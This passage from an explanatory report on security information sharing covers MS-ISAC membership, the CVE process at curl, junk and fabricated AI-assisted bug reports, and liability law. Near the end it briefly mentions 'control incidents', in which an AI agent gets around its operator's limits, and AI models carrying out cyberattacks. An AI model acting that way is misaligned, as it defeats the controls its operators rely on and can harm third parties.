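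Membership fell 70 percent, from 18,574 on the day the federal money ended to 5,618 about eight months later, according to Cybersecurity Dive. All 56 states and territories had belonged, and 23 remained. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, which also cut off nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky reviewed its own security programmes and decided that membership was not "an effective return on investment". Connecticut found the money for now but did not know whether it could continue. The price explains many of the departures, but some governments left because they thought the service was worth less than it cost.

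The free membership had also included many organisations with little interest in the centre. By mid-2026, thousands of local governments had neither paid nor cancelled, and the centre had started removing those that used few of its services. In *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community*, Kizzee (2026), who works for the centre, celebrates passing 5,000 members under the paid model and describes steady growth. That growth is counted from the start of the fees, and membership is far below its level in the free years. Paid membership is probably a better measure of commitment than free membership was.

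Membership is an imperfect measure of commitment, because states can buy it for all their local governments. Fifteen states had done so, and their purchases accounted for 2,895 of the 5,618 members. Texas made more than 6,000 public bodies eligible through November 2026 with one purchase, according to Government Technology's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model*. If Texas is among the 15, most of the bodies eligible through state purchases had not enrolled.

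Losing 70 percent of its members barely affected the centre's supply of data. It still collected from about 400,000 computers and other devices, thousands of users of its web-address filtering and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors, and all three numbers had fallen only slightly. Members run these tools for their own protection, and the centre gets the data as a by-product. The organisations that left apparently had few of them. The centre says its analysis has not suffered, but it has an incentive to say so while it is trying to recruit members.

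Telecom companies founded a new centre because some of them hesitated to share sensitive data with their existing ISAC, which dates from 1984 and sits inside CISA. Mark Clancy, T-Mobile's chief security officer, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies had held back reports of apparently minor activity that turned out to be part of larger attacks. Eight companies announced the new Communications Cybersecurity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (C2 ISAC) on 19 May 2026. AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026) explains that their heads of security make up its board. Government officials will not take part in its discussions, but the centre plans to share its findings with federal agencies.

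Clancy gave an example of how such exchanges can help. Criminals use devices called SIM boxes to send spam that is hard to block. A company may find a box on its own network while the server controlling it is on a competitor's, so neither can see the whole operation. T-Mobile shared the signs it had found, and other companies used them to find and block boxes on their networks. This lesson about attackers' methods spread through the older channels, which weakens the case that the companies needed a new centre to share. The C2 ISAC is too young to show whether members will stay.

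### What predicts participation decay

Dependence on one contributor or one funder is the clearest warning sign. Suppose a scheme gets all its material from one contributor, which has a 20 percent chance of leaving each year. (The rate is invented, but AIS came close to relying on a single contributor in 2024.) The scheme then has about a two in three chance of losing everything within five years. If ten contributors each supplied a tenth of the material and each had the same chance of leaving, independently of the others, the average loss would be the same. But the chance of losing more than half the material in any one year would fall from 20 percent to about 0.6 percent.

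Relying on one funder also puts a sharing scheme at risk. When CISA withdrew funding, more than 18,000 organisations lost free membership at once. Spreading the cost over many payers protects a scheme if one withdraws, but not if a recession strains every state budget at the same time. The US government's planned AI-ISAC would face the same choice between a single public funder and fees that keep some organisations out.

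Contributions last longer when they take no extra work. The MS-ISAC's sensors kept sending data, and AIS recovered in 2024 through a platform that already held its customers' indicators. Small agencies and companies, by contrast, told auditors in 2022 that they could email a report but lacked the staff and tools to convert it into the format AIS required. Schemes that need a separate effort from each contributor also need staff to keep persuading people to make it. The MS-ISAC has replaced its personal welcome for new members with a self-guided online tour, a saving that could lose it members later.

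The number of members is a poor predictor of how much they share, because joining a free scheme commits an organisation to very little. Membership of CISA's scheme grew 142 percent in the two years to 2018. Yet according to DHS OIG, 243 of the 252 participants shared no indicators that year, and the scheme's manager spent the equivalent of one day a week on it.

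## Who keeps public vulnerability databases accurate, and how are they gamed?

Unlike Automated Indicator Sharing, which had too few contributors, the public list of software flaws has so many that its maintainers can't keep up. New entries, called CVE records, passed 100,000 for the year in November 2026 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). Some describe serious dangers, while others describe flaws that will probably never hurt anyone, reported by people who may have wanted money or credit.

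No single body checks all of these records. The non-profit MITRE runs the CVE programme with money from CISA. More than 500 organisations, many of them software makers, assign CVE numbers and write the records. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, copies the records into its National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and adds detail to some of them.

### One flaw, from discovery to patch

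curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and servers contain it or its library, libcurl, in some 30 billion copies. AISLE's *CVE-2026-10536* describes a flaw in libcurl that AISLE, a firm that searches code with AI, discovered. In certain conditions the library went on using a piece of memory after giving it up, which can crash a program. To trigger the flaw, an application had to set a rarely used option, reset the transfer and then close it.

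*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), by curl's lead developer, describes the usual route for reporting a suspected vulnerability in curl. The finder submits a report through HackerOne, a website where only the finder and curl's seven-person security team can see it. Someone on the team replies within an hour on average. The team tests the claim, agrees a severity with the finder and writes a patch. In this process, called *coordinated disclosure*, the finder tells the maker first and withholds the details until users can get a fix, because publishing earlier would show attackers a way into every copy.

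curl reserved the number CVE-2026-10536 on 1 June 2026. On 24 June it published an advisory, *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF*, and its next version, 8.21.0, contained the fix. The CVE record became public on 3 July, by the dates in Lutra Security's copy of the record. The NVD then listed the flaw with a severity score and the affected versions. NIST calls this added detail *enrichment*, and companies depend on it, because a vulnerability scanner works by comparing the software on a company's computers with the versions in the database.

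Users got the patch from whoever supplies their software. Debian's *CVE-2026-10536* tracks which releases of that operating system still need it. The maintainers of Julia, a programming language whose packages include libcurl, issued their own warning.

### What a shared number makes possible

A common number saves an administrator from having to work out whether warnings from Debian, Julia and a national security agency describe one flaw or three. Each organisation can add what it knows, and software can combine the information. When curl released a later batch of fixes on 14 October, CERT-FR, France's response centre, listed the new flaws by number the same day in *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Curl* (2026).

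Old records also help people find new flaws. Stenberg says that as soon as curl announces a set of CVEs, researchers give them to AI models and ask for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code. A review of curl with Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, started from curl's public list of past flaws. Flaws found this way can be added to the public record, where both defenders and attackers can use them to find more.

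Assigning a vulnerability a number doesn't fix it, though. Stenberg describes a call with a large US power company whose scanner had found a vulnerable copy of libcurl on a Windows computer. The company asked the curl project to update it. The company knew about the flaw from the shared record but couldn't safely fix it, because another application had installed that copy and only that application's maker could safely replace it.

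Each record also creates work for everyone who uses the software, because security teams look it up and many schedule an update. The reporter does none of this work, so a record of a trivial flaw can do more harm than good.

### Vendors that judge their own flaws

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign CVE numbers. Many are vendors that record flaws in their own products, which makes sense because the people who wrote a program can usually tell fastest whether a reported flaw is real. But customers and journalists may judge a vendor's products by how many CVEs they have, so the vendor also has a reason to decide that a flaw doesn't deserve one.

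curl became a CNA partly to stop outsiders from filing what Stenberg calls "bogus" records against it. Its first dispute shows how the check on vendors works. In late 2025 a researcher found that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a web address that began with a dot. Such addresses are illegal in the internet's naming system, so an attacker would normally need a foothold on the victim's own machine. curl fixed the bug on 8 December and refused to issue a CVE.

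The researcher appealed to MITRE, which contacted curl on 10 February 2026 and asked for its reasons again in May and June. curl gave much the same answer each time, and on 24 June MITRE sided with curl. The decision looks sensible, but it took four and a half months, and MITRE's letter only quotes curl's explanation and agrees with it. Anyone could check that explanation, because curl's code and its discussion of the report are public. MITRE would find it much harder to test an equally confident answer from a closed-source vendor.

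The right of appeal still restrains vendors. curl considered ignoring all low-severity flaws but could not, Stenberg explains, because another authority would then issue the CVEs.

An appeal requires somebody outside the company to know about the flaw. If a vendor finds and fixes a flaw itself, it can leave the fix out of its release notes, and customers then have no particular reason to update quickly. In late October 2025 Fortinet, which sells network security equipment, released a corrected version of its FortiWeb firewall without mentioning that it closed a hole attackers were already using. It published the CVE record more than two weeks later. The case came to light because researchers had noticed the attacks. Nobody can count the flaws that vendors fix and never record, so the database has no capture rate like the one the US inspector general calculated for hospitals.

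### One flaw, three severities

Reporters and vendors also disagree about how serious a flaw is. Penligent, a security company, lists three ratings of CVE-2026-10536. The curl project rated it Low, Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, scored it 4.7 out of 10 (Moderate), and CISA scored it 9.8 (Critical).

These scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The rater answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker can strike over a network and whether the attack is difficult, and a formula turns the answers into a number. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within one component, the score is

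6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + 8.22 × V × D × P × U

rounded up to one decimal place, with a ceiling of 10. C, I and A are the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0.56 if high and 0 if there is none. V, D, P and U describe the route of attack, its difficulty, the access rights it needs and whether a user has to do something. CISA judged that the effects of this flaw do stay within one component, and gave the most alarming answer to the other seven questions. That makes the first part 5.87 and the second 3.89, for a total of 9.76.

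Now suppose a rater thinks the attack is difficult, which lowers D from 0.77 to 0.44, and expects a crash but no theft or alteration of data, which sets C and I to 0. The parts become 3.60 and 2.22, and the score falls to 5.9. These two changes of judgement take the flaw from Critical to Medium. The formula also doesn't account for how few programs use the option that triggers the flaw.

curl doesn't provide CVSS scores, because Stenberg thinks a project can't rate a flaw without knowing how people use the software. That is a fair objection, but the database has a space for a score and somebody else filled it. The 9.8 then spread. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, repeats it, and so does Julia's *JLSEC-2026-1197*. Each copy makes the score look better supported than it is.

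Honest raters often disagree, so a high score doesn't prove gaming. NIST, which runs the NVD, checks CNAs by rescoring a sample of their records. *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 07/08/2026* shows that NIST agreed with 227 of 320 answers (70.9 percent) from VulDB, a company that catalogues flaws. NIST's June check of VulnCheck, a similar company, found 87.8 percent agreement. Neither company makes the products it rates, so neither has a vendor's reason to understate a flaw, yet in one of the disagreements VulDB rated the possible damage lower than NIST did.

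### Reports written for money

Pilots may file a report to gain a waiver, while people who report software flaws may do it for a *bounty*, a payment for each valid flaw. curl began paying bounties in April 2019, from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. By Stenberg's account, the programme led to 87 confirmed flaws and paid out more than $100,000, or roughly $1,150 per flaw.

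At first more than 15 percent of reports were real, so the average report earned its sender about $170. In 2025 the share dropped below 5 percent and the average fell to less than $60, which is still good pay for five minutes with a chatbot but not for two days of research. Maintainers had to read at least 19 invalid reports to find each real one.

Some of the reports were fabricated. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts a talk in which Stenberg described one from May 2025. It came with a demonstration and a log from a debugging tool, but the log was fake and the function named in the report did not exist in curl. Stenberg wasted a lot of time on it.

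curl tried one remedy after another.

| Measure | What happened | Cost to honest reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters must declare any use of AI | Three or four did, then people stopped admitting it | Small, though candid users of AI risked suspicion |
| Bans | Banned people opened new accounts | Small |
| Public ridicule | Some effect, but not enough | A beginner's mistake could become a public embarrassment |
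| No more bounties (end of January 2026) | Reports fell at first, then rose, with far fewer fakes | Loss of up to $10,000 a flaw |
| No reports accepted in July 2026 | One arrived, by private email | Real flaws had to wait |
| Minor flaws go to a public tracker (from 26 October 2026) | Outsiders can help to assess and fix them | Attackers can read them before users have a fix |

People also urged curl to charge a small fee for each report. Stenberg rejected the idea because handling foreign payments and refunds would create extra work, and because a fee would discourage some people who had found real flaws.

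It isn't clear how much ending the bounty achieved. In early February Stenberg thought it might make little difference. By the end of the month the flood of junk reports had "dried out substantially", he wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026), but curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which might have confused the people sending them. In March curl returned to HackerOne, still without bounties. Reports then doubled, and 15 to 16 percent of them were real, according to a summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

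Money was probably part of the problem, but other projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no comparable flood of fake reports in 2025. Better AI tools also arrived at about the time the bounty ended. When someone asked online why the quality had improved so suddenly, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". This suggests that dropping the bounty removed a motive for sending fakes, and that better tools accounted for most of the remaining improvement.

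Honest reporters kept reporting flaws after curl stopped paying bounties. The bounty programme confirmed 87 flaws in almost seven years, and curl confirmed 81 in 2026 alone by November. Many people now report for credit, which curl can give for free. In June, AISLE advertised its six new curl CVEs as more than twice the total of the nearest rival platform, in *AISLE Discovers 6 CVEs in curl* (2026). A company that sells security tools can earn more from that claim than from any bounty. But credit depends on the number of CVEs, not their importance, so people still have a reason to argue that a trivial bug is a vulnerability.

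### When the reports became good

Sound reports proved harder to handle than fake ones because curl can't discard them. The project now receives reports at four to five times the 2024 rate. In *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, Stenberg told colleagues that 18 reports had arrived in 24 hours, as many as had arrived in two months two years earlier. He was spending nearly all his working time on them, and his wife had become worried about his hours.

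The July pause was a response to exhaustion more than to gaming. The rules for CNAs require an answer within 72 hours for some critical flaws. curl decided to ignore the rules for a month, reasoning that another authority could issue a number in an emergency, though none had to. Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long time, but admitted that nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited.

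AI tools vary widely in how much they find and how well they judge it. The Mythos review in May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the curl project accepted only one, which was of low severity. Stenberg concluded then that most of the excitement about the model was marketing. In September, however, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's new scanner to find CVE-2026-92392, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading data to it. In *A UAF turned RCE*, Stenberg (2026) calls it one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time. The project rated it High, the first curl flaw to get that rating since October 2023.

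That case also shows coordinated disclosure working under pressure. The team received the report on 15 September and confirmed it within hours. They shortened their release cycle by two weeks and gave Linux distributors and paying customers advance warning. They published the fix and the details together on 14 October, 29 days after the report. Waiting was easier because the team judged a real attack extremely difficult.

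In November the same scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. By Stenberg's count, 41 were real defects, of which five were vulnerabilities and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the weakness it described.

That second figure is partly the result of a change at curl, where the maintainers, facing so many reports, had decided to require more before calling a bug a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg is open about this, and it is understandable that a tired team would ignore flaws that need an absurd sequence of commands. But a vendor under pressure can publish fewer CVEs this way without making its software any safer, and outsiders would not know unless the vendor disclosed the change.

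Public handling of minor flaws is the more promising response, because over 90 percent of curl's reports in recent years were rated below High severity. It lets people outside the team share the work and see how the team reached each verdict. The drawback is that attackers know about a flaw for longer before users get a release that fixes it. Stenberg accepts this for flaws that are "not terrible".

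### The databases fall behind

curl can at least see all its reports. The NVD has to deal with everybody's. CVE submissions rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, to more than three and a half times the earlier number, and a backlog built up from early 2024. In April 2026 NIST gave up trying to enrich every record and began to concentrate on the most dangerous ones, as Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) reports. For the rest, companies have to rely on whatever the CNA supplied. If that leaves out the affected versions, a scanner may not connect the record with the software on a company's computers, and the flaw stays there although the list includes it.

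Forecasters expected growth in 2026, but the number of CVE records had passed 100,000 with six weeks of the year left, more than they had predicted. In February, FIRST, an association of incident response teams, thought 70,000 to 100,000 records "entirely possible" for the year, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). jgamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) later gave an estimate of 65,632.

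The count overstates how much the danger has grown. According to the same forecast, its numbers depended on a few bulk contributors, including GitHub, whose advisory database was adding records in a "backfill campaign". As with hospital reports, a rising total can mean people are looking harder.

The programme also nearly lost its funding. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its government contract to run CVE would expire the next day. CISA extended it for 11 months at the last moment, and several members of the programme's board announced a foundation to make CVE less dependent on a single government. Without MITRE, the 500 CNAs could have kept writing descriptions of flaws, but they would have lost the assurance that no two of them were using the same number for different flaws or different numbers for the same flaw.

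CISA has since turned to the quality of CVE data, and in September 2026 it published a framework that divides quality into four dimensions, which gHale (2026) summarises in *Change on Horizon for CVE Program*. The CVE Program already praises CNAs that fill in their records properly. According to its May 2026 newsletter, 261 are on its recognition list, about half of all CNAs. Praise does little to tempt anyone into filing false records, but it also does little to motivate the other half, who may see no gain in the extra work.

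### Gold Eagle

The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026 to deal with the flaws that AI systems are finding. President Trump had ordered the clearinghouse in June. It is meant to collect findings from government and industry, rank them and coordinate repairs in essential services such as banks, hospitals and power networks. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that it brings AI developers together with the companies that run those services, partly to avoid duplicating work.

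If four AI companies scan the same library, its maintainers may get four differently worded reports of the same flaw, and someone has to read all four to discover that. A clearinghouse could save that person time by merging the reports before passing them on. It could also tell a small team which of 45 findings to look at first.

But Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw. At the launch, the government had not named the agency that would run it day to day, or explained how it would protect the data or fit with CISA's existing programmes, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). A list of unpatched flaws in hospitals and power networks would be very valuable to an attacker. The National Security Agency, which Trump told to help set up the scheme, also breaks into foreign computers, so vendors may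 want a promise that it won't keep flaws secret for its own use. The FAA's near-miss scheme, which preceded NASA's, led pilots to ask for a similar promise before they reported anything.

*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that, a month after Gold Eagle's launch, experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first. The early coverage describes plans and reports no repairs by Gold Eagle. Those plans don't include more people to write patches, which curl's maintainers say they are short of. Stenberg has asked the companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers and offered support contracts that would continue through the July pause, but no new customer signed up.

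## Does legal protection make organisations share?

Besides attackers, a vendor that sends its unpatched flaws to Gold Eagle has to worry that customers could sue it, a regulator could fine it, or a journalist could ask the government for the list. US lawmakers have tried to remove such fears one industry at a time, expecting organisations to share more once sharing is legally safe. That expectation is hard to test because each law covers only some of the fears and organisations rarely explain why they stayed silent.

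### Five fears and three sets of rules

Private lawsuits are the most obvious worry. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. A plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use all of that. Regulators can impose penalties even when no injured person sues.

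Antitrust law forbids competitors to coordinate, so rivals who share information worry about looking like a cartel. This fear is probably greater than the risk, at least in cybersecurity, since the US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Anything a company sends to a government agency may also become public through a records request. Even with legal protection, a company that admits a failure may lose customers.

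| Fear | Patient Safety Act (2005) | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Rules for airline data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private lawsuits | Privilege for reports and analysis made for a Patient Safety Organization | No lawsuit over the sharing itself; lawsuits over the breach can go ahead | No privilege in federal statute, so judges decide |
| Regulators' penalties | Regulators can't normally demand the material but can use their own evidence | Agencies may not use shared data to penalise the sender | FAA policy limits the use of most reports |
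| Antitrust | No exemption | Exemption for exchanging threat data | No exemption |
| Records requests | Exempt | Exempt, under state laws too | The FAA may not release the data |
| Reputation | Fines for people who leak the material | Senders can stay anonymous | De-identification |

Under the Patient Safety Act, protection depends on why a hospital created a document. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the prescribed dose. The patient's chart, an incident form and a committee's analysis may all describe the event. The patient's lawyer can get the chart, because the Act doesn't protect medical records. The lawyer normally can't get the analysis if the hospital prepared it for a Patient Safety Organization. The incident form is harder to classify, because the hospital may also have needed it for other purposes. The nurse can testify about the dose even if the documents are protected.

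The 2015 Act mainly protects sharing itself. Nobody can successfully sue a bank for passing on an attacker's address, provided the bank followed the Act's rules, such as removing personal information it knew had nothing to do with the threat. The Act also covers companies' monitoring of their own networks, which might otherwise break wiretapping rules, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). But customers can still sue if criminals steal their data from the bank. The Act concerns technical information about threats and defences, so it largely excludes accounts of the management failures behind a breach.

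The airline rules are the narrowest because they cover only what the FAA releases. Congress barred the FAA from releasing safety information that airlines volunteer, and in 2012 it exempted reports from airline programmes such as ASAP and FOQA from public records requests. A crash victim's lawyer can still ask the airline for the same reports.

Partial legal protection can leave behaviour unchanged. In an invented example, a company expects sharing an incident to cost it 100: 40 from private lawsuits, 20 from regulators, 10 from antitrust and records requests, and 30 from damage to its reputation. A law that protects it from regulators, antitrust and records requests cuts the cost to 70. Among companies with these costs, the law changes the decision only for those that expect to gain between 70 and 100 from sharing. Those that expect less still stay silent, and those that expect more would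 have shared anyway.

Automated Indicator Sharing had the 2015 Act's full protection, yet only two of its 188 participants shared an indicator in 2017. So the risks the Act removes can't have been the only obstacle for most of them.

### Three court tests

Legal protection reassures people only if they expect it to hold up in court. In 2004, about four in five Florida voters approved an amendment to the state constitution that lets patients see a hospital's records of "adverse medical incidents". The family of Marie Charles, who suffered a severe neurological injury at Southern Baptist Hospital in Jacksonville, sued and asked for such records. The hospital withheld some of its incident reports, arguing that the 2005 federal law made them privileged because it had collected them for a Patient Safety Organization.

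A state appeal court agreed with the hospital in 2015, but the Florida Supreme Court reversed that decision in January 2017, in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida*. Florida law already required hospitals to keep incident reports, so the court held that a hospital couldn't make them secret by also sending them to a federal scheme. It also held that the federal law did not override the amendment. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2017.

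The federal health department had taken a similar view of mandatory records in 2016, so the result was not peculiar to Florida. A hospital can respond by keeping two files on the same event, one for the state and one for its Patient Safety Organization, but this creates extra work. A nurse filling in a form also can't easily tell which file a court will order the hospital to disclose.

The ruling's effect on reporting is unknown. In a 2019 review, the health department's inspector general found that 59 percent of US general acute-care hospitals worked with a Patient Safety Organization. Privilege may have attracted some of them, but larger hospitals had another reason to join. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, insurers on the public marketplaces could contract with these hospitals only if they met patient safety conditions.

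Airlines have had even less certainty. In 2006, Comair Flight 5191 crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, after its crew tried to take off from the wrong runway, which was too short. The crash killed 49 of the 50 people on board. The families' lawyers asked for reports that pilots had filed under Comair's ASAP, and in 2008 a federal judge ordered Comair to hand them over. Congress had restricted disclosure by the FAA but had not given airlines a privilege, and the judge declined to create one. But in 1997, in a case over an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, a federal judge in Florida had recognised a limited privilege for such reports because releasing them could discourage pilots from writing more.

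The Comair ruling does not appear to have damaged airline reporting, which suggests that fear of lawsuits is not decisive. Several ASAPs lapsed in late 2008, including Comair's, but the unions' complaint was that airlines used reports to punish pilots. The programmes returned without any new legal privilege, and airlines now forward most of the reports that NASA receives. Lawsuits may matter less because passengers' families sue the airline, which can usually insure against the claim, while pilots worry mainly about losing their licences and jobs.

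In cybersecurity, customers sue the same organisation that writes the report. In 2019 a hacker took personal data on about 100 million people in the United States from the bank Capital One. The bank's law firm had the security company Mandiant investigate and report to the lawyers. When customers sued, the bank claimed that the report was *work product*, meaning material that was prepared because of expected litigation and that an opponent normally can't demand.

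In May 2020, a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over the report, and a district judge upheld the order in June. Capital One already had Mandiant on retainer for such incidents, and the law firm's agreement covered the same work on much the same terms. The bank had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned a very similar report even without a lawsuit.

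The bank's circulation of its report helped to show that the report had an ordinary business purpose, which is the most troubling part of the ruling for anyone who wants companies to learn from one another. A company that sends its findings to an ISAC would give its opponents the same argument. The 2015 Act prevents companies from losing privilege when they give threat data to the federal government, but that protection does not cover a full forensic report sent to competitors.

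### What investigators stop writing down

Lawyers have adjusted to rulings like this one. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people who work on breaches, including lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators. They found that lawyers often hire the investigators, control what the investigators tell the client, and keep the findings from most of the client's staff. Lawyers also tell investigators not to recommend improvements, because a list of what the company should have done is useful to a plaintiff. Some prefer investigators who don't already know the client's network, since an existing relationship weakens the claim that the work was for litigation. Lawyers increasingly ask for no final report.

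Lawyers also often refuse to give written findings to insurers, regulators or the police. An insurer that sees hundreds of breaches could work out which defences fail most often, but it needs the findings to do so. Here the desire for legal protection causes the lesson to be lost at the analysis step of the five-step chain from event to change, before anyone decides whether to share it. A scheme that promises its members more confidentiality can't fix this, because nobody wrote the report.

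Interviews show that these practices exist but not how many breach investigations they affect. Some firms would not have written a thorough report anyway, especially small ones that only want their systems running again. Still, the interviewees described their own work, and many had little to gain from admitting that it left their clients less safe.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting breach investigations whether or not a lawyer is involved. In exchange, companies would have to disclose specified evidence and analysis about the attack. Companies would then have no reason to send everything through a law firm, but part of the sharing would be compulsory, and they may like that less than the current arrangement.

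### When the 2015 Act lapsed

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act expired on 30 September 2025, the date Congress had set in the law, just as the government shut down. It was later restored, so the lapse is a natural test of whether its protections matter.

| Date | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during the shutdown |
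| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | Temporary extension |
| A few days at the turn of February 2026 | Lapsed again |
| February to 30 September 2026 | Second extension |
| 2 September 2026 | New law moves the expiry date to 11 December |

News accounts count the lapses differently. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) matches the table, while Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026) refers to "a handful" of lapses in two years. Stan's *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (2026) mentions the January lapse but not the extensions that followed, which could leave the impression that the protections are gone, though they were still in force on 8 December 2026. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) identifies the September extension as Public Law 119-103.

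On 8 December, House leaders introduced a bill to fund the government until 19 March 2027 that would also extend the Act, according to Matishak. Unless that bill or a similar one becomes law, the Act expires at the end of 11 December.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how the lapses affected sharing. *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) reports that industry groups and federal officials had warned that companies would share less, but they wanted the law renewed, and their warnings aren't evidence of an effect. The inspector general's yearly counts for Automated Indicator Sharing end with 2024, before the first lapse.

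Even good counts would be hard to interpret. The shutdown sent home most of the staff of CISA, the agency that receives the data, at the same time, so a drop could have occurred because fewer people were there to receive reports rather than because companies were nervous about sending them. A single contributor can also change the totals by far more than a legal effect of 20 or 30 percent would, as one platform did in 2024. A better test would follow the same companies week by week and compare those whose lawyers stopped them from sharing with those whose lawyers did not.

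The lapses were also milder than a repeal would be. Congress had kept the protections for anything companies shared before the expiry date. Many companies expected a renewal, and the first lapse lasted only six weeks. A firm that has spent months connecting its systems to a feed may not disconnect them over such a short lapse. If sharing did hold up, that would show that companies can tolerate a short gap in protection, but they might still share less if the law were repealed permanently.

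Repeated short extensions may themselves do harm. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State, quoted by The IT Nerd, calls them "counterproductive". A legal department approving a five-year sharing agreement can't assume protection beyond the next deadline, so it may write the agreement as if it had no protection. Industry groups and the White House want a multi-year renewal. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that it has stalled because Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech, which is a separate issue from liability.

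### Private meetings with the government

Companies had relied on another legal arrangement, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which had let officials meet utilities, banks and other operators in private since 2006. Without an exemption, the Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires groups that advise the government to hold open meetings and keep public records, and an electricity company is unlikely to describe its weakest substations in public.

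The Department of Homeland Security ended CIPAC in March 2025, and members complain that the 2015 Act doesn't fill the gap. The Act protects exchanges of technical threat data, but not necessarily discussions in which several companies and an agency agree how to protect a whole sector. Companies and agencies can still talk one to one or through an ISAC, but an official who wants a joint recommendation has to consider whether the group has become an advisory committee.

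In February 2026, the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop described a replacement panel as forthcoming. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, was discussing it alongside plans for an AI-ISAC. The panel matters to those plans because AI developers who join a government-backed centre will want to know whether its meetings, and what they admit there, can become public. The need for a replacement also shows that a department can withdraw what it granted by administrative decision in the same way, which makes a statute more reassuring than a policy, at least when Congress renews it.

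### Leniency for AI developers who report

The 2015 Act does not fit failures of AI itself well. Hoefer explains that US guidance of October 2026 separates a cybersecurity incident, in which somebody's system or information is the target, from a control incident, in which an AI agent is the source. An agent that gets around its operator's limits without attacking anyone else may leave no threat indicator to share. A developer that told its rivals about such an incident could be outside the Act's liability protection and antitrust exemption, although some details, such as a software flaw the agent exploited, might be covered.

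Federal policy on this changed direction within weeks. In October, President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At the time, the administration was presenting legal liability as its way of enforcing AI safety (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules, though experts doubted that existing US law covered agents acting on their own.

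On 12 November the task force met and considered easing that pressure. Reports of the meeting differ on what happened, who would benefit and what was on offer:

| | Reuters | Chinese report |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A statement from an administration spokesperson | An official who asked for anonymity because the meeting was private |
| What happened | Members discussed options | Task force officials advised agencies to relax enforcement |
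| Who would benefit | Operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies | AI companies that report serious security incidents |
| Terms | None given | A cap on regulatory liability for 12 months or longer |

The Chinese report is 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a financial site's version of a story from the tech outlet IT之家. It adds the officials' reasoning that agencies' old thresholds for acting on cyber incidents might be out of date and discourage companies from sharing important information. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), from the French trade press, likewise describes the task force as encouraging regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks.

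The accounts are compatible on that point, since officials can discuss an idea and advise agencies to adopt it at the same meeting. They differ more on who would benefit. Reuters, working from the official statement, mentions legal fears only in relation to infrastructure operators, and describes the work on AI developers as national standards for reporting safety incidents. The difference matters because few people would object to sparing a bank a fine when it reports an attack in which it was the victim, whereas a developer that reports an attack by its own agent is responsible for the agent that did the damage.

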